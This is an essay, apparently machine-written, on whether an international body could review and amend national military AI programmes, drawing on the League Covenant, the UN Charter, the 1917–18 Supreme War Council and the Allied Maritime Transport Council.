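# International bodies empowered to review national military AI programmes

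## What it means to review and amend a national military plan

Governments have at times let a body outside their own chain of command review their military plans, whether for a campaign, the size of an army or a new weapon, and occasionally have those plans changed. Allied governments set up councils of this sort during the First World War. The founders of the League of Nations and the United Nations wrote versions of the idea into their treaties, and arms-control agencies later adopted parts of it for nuclear and chemical weapons. No equivalent body exists for military AI. Whether one could exist depends on what it would do with a national programme. A programme here means a government's plan to develop, buy, deploy or use a military capability, including its budget, quantities and timetable.

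Suppose a state decides to give all its armed forces an AI system that picks out targets from satellite and drone imagery, and to build a large military training cluster, a data centre full of specialised chips for training AI models. Who outside that state could see the plan, object to it, or have it changed?

Half of the example already exists. In March 2026 the US Deputy Secretary of War, Steve Feinberg, decided to make the Maven Smart System a program of record, a status that brings stable long-term funding. Maven, built by Palantir, analyses data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports to identify possible targets. It was already the US military's main AI operating system, during a campaign of thousands of strikes on Iran, according to a Reuters story carried by Newsmax (*Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System*, 2026). By September more than 100,000 personnel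 were using it (Harper, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, 2026). Feinberg announced the decision in an internal letter, and the public learned of it because Reuters saw the letter.

Foreign governments could read the published budget, spy or protest, but neither they nor any international body could require a change. UN talks in November 2026 produced only a two-year mandate to draft an instrument on autonomous weapons, and states have yet to settle the instrument's legal force (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues, 2025), a study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, proposes checkpoints that an AI project would have to pass, but places them inside national governments. It leaves dialogue, voluntary norms and confidence-building measures to the international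 level.

### The ladder of powers

"Oversight" can mean anything from reading a plan to running the project. The powers below are in rough order from weakest to strongest, with the training cluster as the example. In the table, "compute" means the chips and computing time that developers use to train and run AI models.

| Power of the outside body | What it would mean for the training cluster |
|---|---|
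| Receive information | The state reports the cluster's cost, size and completion date. |
| Question | The body asks which models the cluster will train, and the state has to answer. |
| Publish a judgement | The body announces that the cluster is far larger than its declared purpose needs. |
| Recommend changes | The body advises the state to halve the number of chips, and the state may decline. |
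| Require resubmission | The state may not start building until it comes back with a plan that meets the objections. |
| Set a ceiling | The body fixes the maximum compute the state may devote to military training. |
| Approve or veto | The state may build only if the body votes in favour. |
| Take over the activity | The body owns and runs the cluster, and the state applies for time on it. |

The top of the table covers review, in which an outside body receives a national programme, questions it and states a judgement on it. The power to amend begins at required resubmission. From that point on, the body can change the programme, or block it until the state changes it, without asking for the state's consent again. A recommendation does not amount to a power to amend, however sharply the body words it. As worded, the 1917 Rapallo agreement did not grant that power either, since it let an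 Allied council propose changes to national war plans.

A ceiling belongs with the powers to amend only where a body can set it, tighten it or refuse to lift it against the wishes of the state concerned. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe limited the continent to under 40,000 battle tanks, but the states negotiated that number among themselves and no outside body altered anyone's plan. A target, unlike a ceiling, is a minimum that a body asks states to reach, so it pushes them to expand their programmes.

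Most of the global mechanisms at the UN offer only the weakest form of review. The General Assembly created a standard report on military spending in 1980, which the United Nations' *The Security We Need* (2025) describes as a transparency measure meant to prepare for later cuts. In 1991 it added a register of conventional arms, where states list the major weapons they import and export. The register is not binding, and 66 countries reported to it in 2007, according to *Update Report No. 1* (2008) by Security Council Report, an independent group that follows the Council's work. Neither mechanism would reveal much about the two AI projects. A computing cluster that a state builds at home is not an arms transfer, and a spending report would probably include it in a total for construction or research.

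The ladder ranks only formal powers. A body's influence also depends on its leverage, meaning what it or its strongest members can withhold or impose when a state does not comply, such as ships, money, supplies or sanctions. A recommendation from a country that controls the supply of chips may move a government more than a veto that no one is prepared to enforce.

### What counts as military AI

Most military uses of AI do not involve a weapon that fires by itself. Persi Paoli and colleagues list command and control, where software helps commanders plan missions and compare courses of action, and intelligence, where it searches sensor data and intercepted communications for patterns. They also list autonomy in uncrewed vehicles and weapons, cyber defence and attack, logistics, training and office work. Some of the command systems use large language models, the technology behind chatbots.

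In *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Palayer and Bruun (2025) distinguish autonomous weapon systems from decision support systems. An autonomous weapon system is commonly described as one that can select and engage targets without human intervention once someone has activated it. A decision support system helps people with targeting, planning or intelligence analysis, but people still make the decisions. Palantir describes Maven, the most widely used AI targeting system in the US armed forces, as a decision support system in which humans select and approve the targets. If that is right, a body with authority over only autonomous weapons could not review Maven.

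States have not agreed on the narrower term either. After more than a decade of talks, they still disagree about how to describe the human role, which systems to include and whether the word "lethal" belongs in the definition. Palayer and Bruun note that Russia and Türkiye hold that an agreed definition must come before any discussion of regulation. This makes disputes over the definition a fairly effective way to delay that discussion. The meaning of "military" also varies, because some countries use their armed forces for policing, border control and disaster relief, while others use them only to fight wars.

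A workable definition for review covers AI used for decision support, targeting, autonomous weapons, cyber operations, and command and control, but not payroll software. Frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, is harder to cover because companies train these models for general use. Maven uses Claude, a model that Anthropic also sells to civilian customers. A reviewer reading the Pentagon's plan would find a software contract, but the work that made the software capable took place in a private company's data centres, for a commercial product. The outsider with some influence over the programme in this case was a contractor. Anthropic and the Pentagon had quarrelled for months over the model's safety guardrails, and the Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk.

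Armies also adapt civilian routing and inventory software for their convoys, and Palayer and Bruun note that civilian models can themselves endanger peace, for instance by helping someone make a prohibited weapon or break into a network. A body that may review only defence ministries will therefore miss much of what makes a military programme powerful. If its authority extends to every large training cluster, it will be regulating a civilian industry, and will have to protect commercial secrets and persuade many more governments and companies.

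Under the 1919 Covenant of the League of Nations, members promised to exchange "full and frank information" on their armaments, their military programmes and their industries "adaptable to war-like purposes". A shipyard or chemical works, like a general-purpose AI model, could serve civilian or military purposes, but converting it took time and left traces. Moving a model from civilian to military use may take little more than a contract and some integration work.

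### The League Covenant, Article 8

On paper, Article 8 gave the League's Council considerable power over national armaments. The Council, a small executive body on which the main victorious powers were to hold permanent seats, had to draw up plans for reducing armaments that took account of each country's geography and circumstances. These were only recommendations at first, drawn up "for the consideration and action of the several Governments". If the governments adopted them, none could then have more ships or guns than its limit allowed "without the concurrence of the Council". The plans were to come up for revision at least every ten years.

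Article 8 thus combined two levels of authority, since limits bound a state only once it had adopted them. Article 1 was stricter for applicants for membership, who had to accept whatever regulations the League might prescribe for their forces and armaments.

Governments never reached the binding stage. The US State Department's annotated edition, *The Covenant of the League of Nations (Art. 1 to 26)*, records that the League organised a preparatory commission in 1925, five years after the Covenant came into force, and that the disarmament conference opened on 2 February 1932. France and Germany could not agree on a formula for land forces. Germany left the conference on 14 October 1933, some nine months after Hitler came to power, and gave notice five days later that it would leave the League. The conference faded out in 1934. Because governments never adopted a general plan, none ever had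 to ask for the Council's concurrence, and the most ambitious clause in the article was still unused when the League dissolved itself in 1946.

Germany's stated reason was that the heavily armed states had refused to disarm as they had promised. This suited a government that wanted to rearm, but it had some basis. The Treaty of Versailles, which contained the Covenant, also limited Germany's army to 100,000 men, and the Allies had written in June 1919 that German disarmament would "facilitate and hasten" a general reduction. The ceilings that did take effect were the ones the victors imposed on a defeated country. The United States stayed outside the League, and its 1921 treaty with Germany specified that the Covenant did not bind the United States.

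### The UN Charter, Article 26

Article 26 of the UN Charter gives the Security Council less than the power to review and amend national military plans. It makes the Council responsible for formulating, with the help of a Military Staff Committee, plans "for the establishment of a system for the regulation of armaments". The stated aim is peace with the least diversion of the world's human and economic resources to arms.

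Later paraphrases tend to go beyond the Charter's wording. *Letter dated 10 November 2008 from the Permanent Representative of Costa Rica* (Urbina, 2008) described plans that the General Assembly would approve. Under the Charter, the Council submits the plans "to the Members of the United Nations", so governments decide, much as in 1919. The article has no equivalent of the Covenant's rule fixing limits once governments had adopted them, its promise of information about programmes, or its ten-year revision.

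The Council made one real attempt to carry out its Article 26 mandate. In February 1947 the UN Security Council (1947) created a Commission for Conventional Armaments, whose jurisdiction excluded atomic weapons because another commission already covered them. The new commission quickly deadlocked because the Soviet Union wanted immediate reductions, while the United States wanted a working system of collective security first. In 1950 the Soviet delegation walked out over who should represent China, and two years later the Council dissolved the commission. Security Council Report says the Council has "conspicuously failed to implement" the mandate.

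Costa Rica used its presidency of the Council in November 2008 to reopen the subject. The five permanent members replied that disarmament was now mainly the General Assembly's responsibility and that the Council should not encroach on it. Security Council Report noted that they often say the opposite, and suspected that they wanted to keep control of arms decisions or protect their export industries. According to the United Nations press account, the debate ended with a Council statement urging states to spend as much as possible on development. The debate produced no plan for regulating armaments. World military spending reached $2.7 trillion in 2024, and Ebo (2026) judges in *Rebalancing Security* that the prospects for Article 26 "have never been bleaker".

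Both articles required the most heavily armed states to agree on a general plan before any state's programme could be examined, and both failed because those states never agreed. Neither council got as far as refusing a particular programme, so the failures are weaker evidence against review than they may seem. But they are good evidence that even a strongly worded treaty clause reveals little about what a body can do.

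### Four questions for every case

To understand how a mandate works in practice, we need to know what the state submitted, who decided and by what vote, what pressure could be used to enforce the decision, and what happened when a state refused.

A reviewing body can amend a military programme only if the state submits it in time. The body can still change a draft that gives quantities and dates, but a yearly spending total arrives after the state has awarded the contracts. Members of the League of Nations at least undertook to exchange information about their programmes, while Article 26 of the UN Charter does not require states to submit anything.

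Voting rules can reverse the effect of a power. The League's Council normally needed the agreement of every member at the table, and a state without a seat could send a representative to sit as a member when the Council discussed matters specially affecting it. Together, these rules would have let a state block a plan for its own forces. Once the state had adopted limits, however, the unanimity rule would have let any other member refuse its request to exceed them. The drafters excluded the votes of interested parties on reports about disputes between states, but not on armaments. That exclusion was an early form of consensus minus one, the rule under which the state under review cannot block a decision alone.

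The Covenant's automatic trade and financial sanctions applied to members that went to war in breach of its rules on disputes, but not to members that only exceeded their arms limits. The League's explicit penalty for exceeding a limit was expulsion, by a vote of all the other members represented on the Council, which would have done little to deter a government already thinking of leaving.

Cases of refusal are the most instructive, and the League's clearest example concerns a war, not an armaments plan. In February 1933 the Assembly adopted a resolution against Japan over its actions in Manchuria. Only Japan voted against it, and its vote did not count because it was a party to the dispute. Japan gave notice of withdrawal a month later, and its membership ended in March 1935.

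## The Supreme War Council, 1917–1918

Two years before the League existed, Britain, France and Italy agreed to submit their war plans to a joint body, the Supreme War Council. It is hard to think of better conditions for review, since the members shared an enemy, feared they were losing to it, and were represented on the Council by their prime ministers. Yet when the Council tried to put some of their troops under joint control in early 1918, the commanders refused to release them. The governments deferred to the commanders until a German breakthrough left them little choice.

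### From Caporetto to Rapallo

Until late 1917 each Allied army largely fought its own war. The British stayed close to the Channel ports, the French covered Paris and hoped to recover their lost provinces, and the Italians attacked Austria. General Tasker Bliss, who became the American military representative on the Council, described this pattern in a 1920 report published in the U.S. Department of State's *Papers Relating to the Foreign Relations of the United States* (1940). One government would start a campaign for its own purposes, and the others would object but then accept it, perhaps because they might want to do the same later.

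In October 1917 a German and Austrian attack routed the Italian army at Caporetto. Britain and France had to pull divisions out of their own lines to save it, and leaders of the three governments met at Rapallo, on the Italian coast. According to the British memorandum *The British Embassy to the Department of State* (U.S. Department of State), the British government had been considering a joint council for some time and had meant to propose it at a coming Allied conference, but the defeat brought the decision forward.

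David Lloyd George, the British prime minister, also had a domestic motive. In the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, the historian Elizabeth Greenhalgh writes that he mistrusted Field Marshal Sir Douglas Haig, the British commander in France, because of the enormous casualties on the Somme in 1916 and at Ypres in 1917. A single Allied commander would have been a Frenchman with authority over Haig, but Lloyd George could not get London to accept more than a council. According to *The Founding of the Supreme War Council in World War I* (2017), a history from the American Battle Monuments Commission, he also hoped to bypass his Western Front commanders and open operations elsewhere. The Council was therefore partly a way for Lloyd George to control his own generals, and much of the resistance to it came from them.

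### What the agreement allowed

The agreement of 7 November 1917 set up a Council of the prime minister and one other minister from each great power fighting on the Western Front. Its task was to "watch over the general conduct of the war" and to prepare recommendations for governments to decide on. General staffs and commanders stayed responsible to their own governments. Under the fourth clause, each country's military authorities would submit their general war plans to the Council, which "ensures their concordance, and submits, if need be, any necessary changes".

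On paper, the Council had the power to recommend changes to the armies' plans, and unusually good access to those plans. The word "ensures", taken alone, could mean that the Council might hold back one army's plan until it fitted the others. But the Council acted "under the high authority of the Governments", and a commander who received a proposed change still answered to his own capital. The agreement contained no voting rule and no penalty. In practice, as Bliss noted in his report, all action had to be unanimous, so the state whose plan was under review could block any change to it.

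The Council was stronger than it looks because the men who made its recommendations also received them at home. If Lloyd George agreed to a change, he could in principle order it in London. This was not true of the United States, which joined on 17 November. President Wilson never attended a wartime session and nobody there could commit him, so Bliss cabled each resolution to Washington for Wilson to accept or reject.

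From the start, it was doubtful whether a prime minister could give such an order in practice. In late 1917 Bliss asked Haig and General Sir William Robertson, the chief of the British general staff, what would happen if the prime ministers adopted a plan that the two of them opposed. They answered that nobody could carry it out without their approval, and that the government would have to remove them and put the Council's advisers in charge. Bliss thought forcing the issue would probably bring the government down.

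The fourth clause still caused a political uproar. Many people thought it would let politicians meddle in strategy, and according to ABMC, the uproar and bad war news brought down the French premier, Paul Painlevé. In the House of Commons, the former prime minister H. H. Asquith warned against a body that would interfere with the "unfettered activity" of governments and their staffs. Lloyd George had asked Washington to join in time for him to announce it in the same debate, and American support eased the criticism somewhat.

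Some critics objected that the clause gave the Council too much control over the armies, but soldiers complained that it gave too little. General Philippe Pétain, the French commander, told Bliss on 25 November that a council could achieve nothing without executive power and the right to use it promptly, and that Lloyd George's version had neither. Georges Clemenceau, who had just replaced Painlevé, did not accept the scheme either. Both men preferred a council of commanders and chiefs of staff that excluded the prime ministers and had one officer to carry out its decisions.

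### The generals at Versailles

The prime ministers were to meet at least once a month. According to the minutes in the Department of the Army's *United States Army in the World War, 1917-1919* (1948), the French wanted to meet in Paris, but Lloyd George insisted on a town outside it so that the Council would both be and appear independent. They settled on Versailles.

Each power kept a permanent military representative there, whose "exclusive function" was to advise the Council. As Greenhalgh's article in 1914-1918-online explains, this rule shut out Robertson, and Lloyd George sent General Sir Henry Wilson instead. France's first choice, General Ferdinand Foch, was chief of the French general staff and could not hold both posts, so his deputy, Maxime Weygand, took the seat. The rule gave the representatives some distance from the staffs whose plans they were reviewing, but it also meant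 that they commanded no troops and could not carry out their own advice.

The military representatives had good access to information. Governments and military authorities had to give their own representative all proposals, information and documents that bore on the conduct of the war. The representatives' staffs pooled much of this material, but each national section also kept correspondence with its own government that it could not properly show to the others. The British section began with 26 officers and 104 clerks and enlisted men. One branch studied every front from the viewpoint of an imaginary commander of all the Allied armies, a second did so from the enemy commander's viewpoint, and a third compiled weekly returns of troops, guns, aircraft and tanks.

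The representatives put their advice in Joint Notes, which all of them had to sign. When they disagreed, they wrote special reports. Greenhalgh counts 51 meetings and 40 unanimous notes, on subjects from aviation to how much of the front in France the British should hold. Clemenceau instructed them to look at each problem from the standpoint of the Allies as a whole. According to Bliss, the Council rejected very few of their recommendations, and it rejected those because it judged them politically impracticable.

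At its third session, from 30 January to 2 February 1918, the Council came close to rejecting part of a national plan. Joint Note 12 proposed standing on the defensive in Europe and launching a British offensive against Turkey. Clemenceau wanted to strike out the offensive, which he thought reckless with the Germans so near Paris, although he said he did not question Britain's right to fight in the east. Haig and Robertson also objected to it, opposing their own prime minister in front of his allies. Lloyd George would not drop it. The Council accepted the whole note and recorded a British assurance that the campaign would take no forces from the Western Front. The review had a real but modest result, since it secured this assurance but left the British plan in place.

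### The general reserve

The same session took up a more ambitious idea, a general reserve that could move from one army's front to another's. Russia had stopped fighting, Germany was moving divisions west, and the Allies expected an attack. Each Allied army had its own reserve, but each commander assumed that the main attack would come on his own front and placed his reserve accordingly. Foch argued for a general reserve, and Joint Note 14 recommended one.

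Troops were already scarce. Haig told the Council that heavy fighting could reduce his 57 divisions to about 35 by the end of October, even with American help. Pétain expected to disband 25 divisions between April and October through normal losses alone. Neither general objected to a shared reserve in principle, but both had reason to dislike giving up divisions to it.

On 2 February the Council created the reserve and put it under a committee, which British and American records came to call the Executive War Board. Foch presided, and the British, Italian and American representatives were the other members. The Department of the Army prints the resolution, which gave the committee far more than a right to advise. In consultation with the commanders, it could:

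- fix the size of the reserve and the contribution of each army;
- choose where the troops would wait;
- decide when and where they would fight, and issue the orders.

National commanders would train and discipline the troops until they moved, but only the committee could order the move. Any member who could not accept a decision on an important point could appeal to the full Council. The committee had full power to amend a commander's plan by taking divisions out of it, because the governments had consented once, in advance.

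No one thought a committee was an efficient way to run a battle. The Americans had proposed a single commander for the reserve. The British, French and Italians refused because they feared what one man might do with it, according to a cable of 17 February by Bliss (1918), in *Tasker Howard Bliss to Henry P. McCain*.

On 6 February the committee wrote to the commanders asking for about 30 divisions, which it called a minimum. This was roughly a seventh of the British, French and Italian total. The United States had a seat on the committee but was to contribute no divisions. The committee's letter and Bliss's later account give different figures for the other three countries, but counting the divisions already serving in Italy separately removes most of the difference. A New Zealand newspaper summarised Bliss's account in 1923 (*War History*, Papers Past).

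| Army | Total share requested on 6 February | Of which already in Italy | Left to find | Commander's answer, according to Bliss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British | 9 or 10 | 3 | 6 or 7 | Haig refused |
| French | 13 or 14 | 4 | 9 or 10 | Pétain agreed to 8 |
| Italian | 7 | 7 | none elsewhere | General Diaz agreed to 6 |

The first obstacle was British law. An order in council of January 1916 made the chief of the general staff responsible for issuing all the government's military orders. Robertson apparently held that orders to the British part of the reserve must therefore come from him, although he would be in London when the committee needed to act. He left office in mid-February, and Henry Wilson succeeded him. Bliss admitted in his cable that people did not understand the cause of the quarrel well, and suspected that it might never have arisen if the committee's head had not been the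 French chief of staff. The quarrel was at least ostensibly about who could sign an order, which the Council's resolution had left for later.

Removing Robertson did not produce any troops. On 2 March Haig replied that he had already committed every division he had against an imminent attack, and that setting six or seven aside would mean remodelling all his plans, which was "clearly impossible". The committee had legal authority to fix his contribution, but Haig called its decision a "suggestion" and regretted that he could not comply. He also had a private arrangement with Pétain for each to help the other.

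Only Haig's own government could now overrule him. Lloyd George had parted with Robertson a fortnight earlier and was evidently unwilling to part with Haig too on the eve of a battle. When the Council met in London on 14 March, Lloyd George said he had concluded that Haig would find it very difficult to spare the men. Clemenceau refused to abandon the principle of the reserve but thought it impossible to withdraw divisions "for the moment". So Pétain's eight divisions never arrived either. Greenhalgh writes that the board failed to persuade the commanders to release any of their own reserves. Bliss gives a more favourable account of Pétain, saying that he had agreed and then backed out along with everyone else.

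The Council then reduced its demand to fit the refusals. The nucleus of the reserve would now be the British and French divisions in Italy, a British division that had just left, and an Italian quota still to be settled. Bliss remarked that the Council was assuming the Italians would cheerfully do what the British and French had declined to do. Lansing, the American secretary of state, expressed his government's "entire approval" of the resolutions in *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Great Britain (Page)*. Four generals went to sound out the Italians but returned without an agreement on the night of 20 March, and the German offensive began the next morning.

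Publicity might have put some pressure on Haig, but on 4 February, at Lloyd George's prompting, the Council's military representatives had asked their governments to prevent any public discussion of the reserve. There were sound military reasons for secrecy, but it meant that a commander could defy the Council without the public hearing of it.

Bliss later claimed that nobody could deny, after the first day of the battle, that Foch's plan was the only one that could have brought help in time. He had sat on the committee, so his verdict deserves somewhat less weight. The plan required four generals to agree within hours, and any of them could have appealed to a council that met about once a month. But the private arrangement between Haig and Pétain did break down much as Foch had feared. Pétain sent more divisions than he had promised, but refused Haig's request for another 20 because he suspected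 that the main attack was still to come on his own front. This is good evidence that the Allies needed a reserve that neither man controlled, though weaker evidence that a committee could have used it.

### Doullens and Beauvais

Within days the Germans were opening a gap between the British and French armies. On 26 March, at Doullens, Clemenceau and Lord Milner of the British War Cabinet made Foch responsible for coordinating the Allied armies on the Western Front. They acted for their two governments, outside any session of the Supreme War Council. Foch could advise and consult but could not give orders, and he spent the next week driving from one headquarters to another to persuade people. At Beauvais on 3 April he told the Allied leaders that his position made him one more source of delay, and that it might be better if he resigned.

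They signed a new agreement within the hour. It gave Foch the strategic direction of military operations and "all the powers necessary" to make coordination effective. The British, French and American commanders kept full tactical control of their armies, and each could appeal to his own government against Foch.

Several English versions of that last clause exist. In Bliss's report and in *Ferdinand Foch's Appointment as Allied Supreme Commander, 3 April 1918*, a commander may appeal if "in his opinion" his army is "placed in danger". In the version that WWI Today reproduces, he may appeal if an order from Foch compromises the army's safety. Bliss's text has "instructions" instead of "order". These differences hardly matter, because in all three versions the commander himself judges the danger and appeals to his own government. The Supreme War Council has no role. The clause also does not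 specify whether he must obey in the meantime, which could affect the outcome of a battle that changed by the hour.

Lloyd George called the clause "a very important reservation" at the Council's next session, in Abbeville on 1 and 2 May, according to a dispatch by Frazier in *The Diplomatic Liaison Officer with the Supreme War Council (Frazier)*. He was right, and Britain probably would not have consented without it. Even so, the clause made it harder for a reluctant commander to refuse. In March Haig could keep his divisions by writing a letter, and others had to find someone to overrule him. After Beauvais he had to claim that an instruction endangered his army, then get his government to say so to its allies in the middle of a crisis.

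Foch's authority spread unevenly after that. In April France and Britain agreed to call him commander-in-chief of the Allied armies in France, and Reading (1918) informed Washington of this in *The British Ambassador on Special Mission (Reading) to the Secretary of State*. Italy accepted his command over Italian troops in France. In Italy itself, it would accept only the weak coordinating role agreed at Doullens, after its delegates learned that full powers would let him remove troops from the Italian front as well as send them there. The Belgians never formally accepted his command, but did what he asked.

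### Failure or preparation

The Council failed the main test of its ability to change national plans. It had the information and, for once, the formal authority, but it could not compel Haig. When he refused, the prime ministers weakened their own decision. Almost seven weeks passed between the resolution and the German attack, but the reserve was never formed.

Greenhalgh judges the Council more generously in her 1914-1918-online article. She writes that at its founding it merely put existing Allied conferences on a regular footing, but that its existence made supreme command more acceptable when the crisis came. Bliss believed much the same. He argued that whoever controlled the general reserve would in effect be commander-in-chief, since no army could plan without knowing what the reserve would do. By accepting the reserve in principle, the national commanders had given up their main objection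 to a supreme commander, perhaps without noticing. The governments had also chosen Foch to head the reserve, which must have made it easier to agree on him at Doullens.

This is plausible but hard to prove, because the German advance towards the gap between the British and French armies in March 1918 was by itself a powerful reason for the change. Bliss conceded this when he wrote that only a disaster that imperilled the whole Allied cause could have overcome the opposition. The Council probably made the change quicker and less bitter, but it is much less likely that it would have brought the change about without the defeat.

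Pétain's warning that a council could not act promptly proved quite accurate in February and March 1918. The other contemporary objection, that politicians would take over strategy, proved exaggerated. Bliss, who had shared the soldiers' doubts in 1917, later wrote that the Council never tried to draw up plans of campaign. It set general policy after consulting the commanders and left the details to them. He thought this restraint wise, though it also meant that the Council made little use of the disputed clause.

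The Council reshaped one national programme. Washington had planned to send complete divisions to France and build an army under its own command. In late March, during the German attack, the military representatives asked in Joint Note 18 that the United States send only infantry and machine-gun units until further notice, and that earlier agreements be changed to match. According to an account reproduced by USGenNet, the American secretary of war and his generals recommended accepting the note on their own terms. *The Adjutant General (McCain) to the Military Representative* (McCain, 1918), a cable to France, reports that Wilson concurred on those terms on 29 March. Wilson could have refused, so the Council could only persuade him and had no power to amend the programme. But the United States was short of ships, and Britain had already agreed to carry the men of six American divisions in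 its own. Because Britain controlled that shipping, it could expect Washington to listen, whereas Haig had not heeded the Council's letter.

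## The Allied Maritime Transport Council, 1917–1919

Britain's control of shipping gave it influence over France and Italy as well as over American troop movements. Both countries depended on cargoes carried in British ships to feed their people, run their railways and make munitions. By late 1917 the Allies had too few ships for all their planned imports, so they set up the Allied Maritime Transport Council to allocate cargo space. Like the Supreme War Council at Versailles, it could not give orders to a government, but by October 1918 it had cut the food and munitions programmes of Britain, France and Italy by more than nine million tons.

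The fullest account is *Allied Shipping Control* (1921) by Arthur Salter, the British civil servant who was the Council's secretary. Salter had good reason to favour the Council, which he had created, but he is frank about its limits.

### Why ships became the limit

Until early 1917 the Allies worried more about paying for supplies than about carrying them. Then German submarines began sinking merchant ships without warning. Britain's losses rose from an average of 24 ocean-going ships a month in 1916 to 80 a month in the first half of 1917. The United States entered the war in April, which largely solved the problem of money but not the shortage of ships. By the end of the year the British, French and Italian merchant fleets had shrunk from 24.5 million tons before the war to 18 million, of which 5.5 million directly served the armed forces.

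A ministry could order and pay for shells in America, but it could not use them until a ship brought them over. The officials who allotted ships therefore had to choose between carrying one country's food and another's steel. According to Salter, they did not want this responsibility and lacked the knowledge for it.

Before the war, the British Empire owned about 4,000 of the world's 8,000 ocean-going vessels, while France, Italy, Belgium and Portugal together had barely 1,000. In 1915 and 1916, some 600 British ocean-going ships were normally working for France and Italy, on varying terms. When coal or some military supply ran short, a French mission would come to London to ask for more ships. British officials then had to guess whether the French need was greater than their own, because no government had yet fully surveyed even its own supplies.

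In January 1917 the three governments set up an Inter-Allied Shipping Committee to survey their needs and plan the use of ships. It achieved nothing. Salter blames the poor state of national planning and the choice of members, who were neither ministers able to commit a government nor the officials who arranged ships and supplies from day to day.

### A council that could not give orders

On 3 November 1917 Britain, France and Italy agreed to share the burden of carrying food and to examine their other needs together. An Allied conference in Paris at the end of the month had to decide what kind of body would do this. Some delegates wanted an international board with full executive power over a common pool of ships. The conference accepted the British argument that no country, least of all Britain or America, would let its representative be outvoted on the ships that supplied its army and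 people. The British also argued that the board's members would lose touch with the departments that ran the ships, and would lack the authority to cut a food or munitions programme.

Salter also argues that if the board had needed unanimity, it would have been no stronger than an advisory body, since each delegate would have opposed anything that hurt his own country. If it had decided by majority, he says, the system would have broken down as soon as a government refused to accept a decision it thought unjust.

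The conference chose a council of ministers instead. Britain sent its shipping controller and its minister of blockade, France its ministers of commerce and munitions, and Italy its minister of supplies and a shipping commissioner. The United States sent Raymond Stevens of its Shipping Board as a delegate. *The Ambassador in Great Britain (Page) to the Secretary of State* explained that the Council would coordinate import programmes while each nation went on managing its own ships.

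The Council had no formal power to amend a programme, but its members had that power at home. If the British shipping controller agreed in the Council to send ships to Italy, he went back to his ministry and gave the order. He did not have to persuade a reluctant general first, as the prime ministers at Versailles did.

Salter, Jean Monnet of France, Bernardo Attolico of Italy and George Rublee of the United States did the daily work in London as the Allied Maritime Transport Executive. Salter was still director of ship requisitioning at the British Ministry of Shipping, so he could act on much of what the four agreed. The Executive was important because the ministers met only four times before the Armistice. During the military crisis between late April and late August 1918, the ministers could not leave their capitals, and the officials kept the system going by telephone, telegram and visits.

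The Council directly commanded one group of ships, the neutral vessels that Britain, France and Italy chartered and placed under its direction. These totalled about 500,000 tons by the autumn. The Executive kept them on work that nobody disputed, such as carrying coal to France and Italy and food to occupied Belgium, because it feared that otherwise every decision about a ship would reopen the argument over whose needs came first.

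### The balance sheet and the Programme Committees

At its first meeting, from 11 to 14 March 1918, the Council received a balance sheet comparing the Allies' planned imports with the amount their ships could carry. The imports exceeded carrying capacity by 10 million tons, which would have required another 2.2 million deadweight tons of shipping in continuous use. The second figure is smaller because deadweight tonnage is the weight a ship can carry at one time, and each ship made several voyages.

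The first balance sheet had no American figures and only partial Italian ones. A British cabinet committee had already cut Britain's programme by four million tons, but the other governments had made no similar cuts, so the countries' figures were not really comparable. By the April meeting the gap had narrowed only to 8.5 million tons, because new military demands kept replacing whatever the officials removed.

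To close the gap, someone had to question each country's demands in detail. On 25 April the Council recommended setting up Programme Committees, according to the Office of the Historian's *Representation of the United States on the Allied Maritime Transport Council*. The committees followed the model of the Wheat Executive, which already bought wheat for the three European Allies and divided it among them. Eventually twenty committees covered goods from wool and timber to explosives and aircraft. Where distance allowed, each committee's members were the officials who controlled its commodity in their own countries.

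A committee collected each country's stated requirements, past consumption and stocks. Its members criticised one another's figures and tried to share any shortage equally, in the way that would least harm the war effort. The committee sent a single programme to the Council and worked out what each country would lose if the total had to be cut. It was supposed to settle rival claims to the same commodity, such as French and British claims to wheat, so that the Council could concentrate on choosing between wheat and munitions.

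The officials knew exactly how many ships they had, but had only rough estimates of the stocks held by private firms and on farms. Salter admits that everyone who submitted a demand wanted a little margin, and that the padding accumulated as each office passed the figures up to the next. The Executive learned to discount the demands, partly by experience and partly by instinct.

The hardest argument was over food. In July 1918, after some areas had come close to starvation the previous winter, the Allied food controllers formed a Food Council and drew up a joint import programme for the coming year. Stevens and Rublee, in *The Ambassador in Great Britain (Page) to the Secretary of State*, reported that it came to 27 million tons for the three European Allies, 4.5 million more than they had imported the year before. This dismayed the shipping officials, who had expected food to need fewer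 ships because harvests had improved.

They proposed that no country should plan to consume more in total than it had in the past year. They also gave the food controllers a common way to weigh imports against troops: every 5,000 tons of imports saved would make it possible to supply 1,000 more American soldiers in France. The Food Council replied that this limit on consumption would endanger civilian morale, and asked for as much shipping as in the previous year. The Transport Council answered on 5 August that it could offer "no prospect whatever" of this.

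The Food Council never formally gave way, but it divided its programme into 18.5 million tons it considered an absolute minimum and about 8 million that could wait. This let the Transport Council start with the minimum. At its meeting from 30 September to 2 October, it provisionally allowed 22 million tons for food, including oats for army horses, a cut of 5 million, and 17.8 million tons for munitions, a cut of 4.2 million. The Armistice followed six weeks later, so the countries never had to keep to these limits for a full year.

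The Council's authority over strictly military plans was much weaker. It asked the army and navy authorities to look for savings in their own use of ships, but it took the needs of the fleets and overseas expeditions as given in its estimates. The American and British governments arranged most of the transport of American troops directly. In October the Council decided not to recommend sending fewer soldiers, although it was prepared to do so if food ran short the next year. It could reduce the supply of steel and nitrates for a military programme, but it did not decide the size of the armies or where they fought.

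### What Britain could withhold

The Council's requests had influence because Britain was supplying the ships its allies lacked. In March 1918 the British Ministry of Shipping agreed to provide any extra shipping France and Italy needed to carry their agreed shares of wheat. In April alone it diverted space for 109,000 tons of cereals to France and 92,000 tons to Italy.

This gave France an incentive to use its own ships for profitable commercial cargoes, since Britain would then have to send more of its ships to carry wheat to France. Britain therefore required that the country providing ships be "satisfied as to the allocation of the tonnage" and with how the country asking for them had arranged its supplies. On paper, this entitled Britain to examine almost everything its allies imported.

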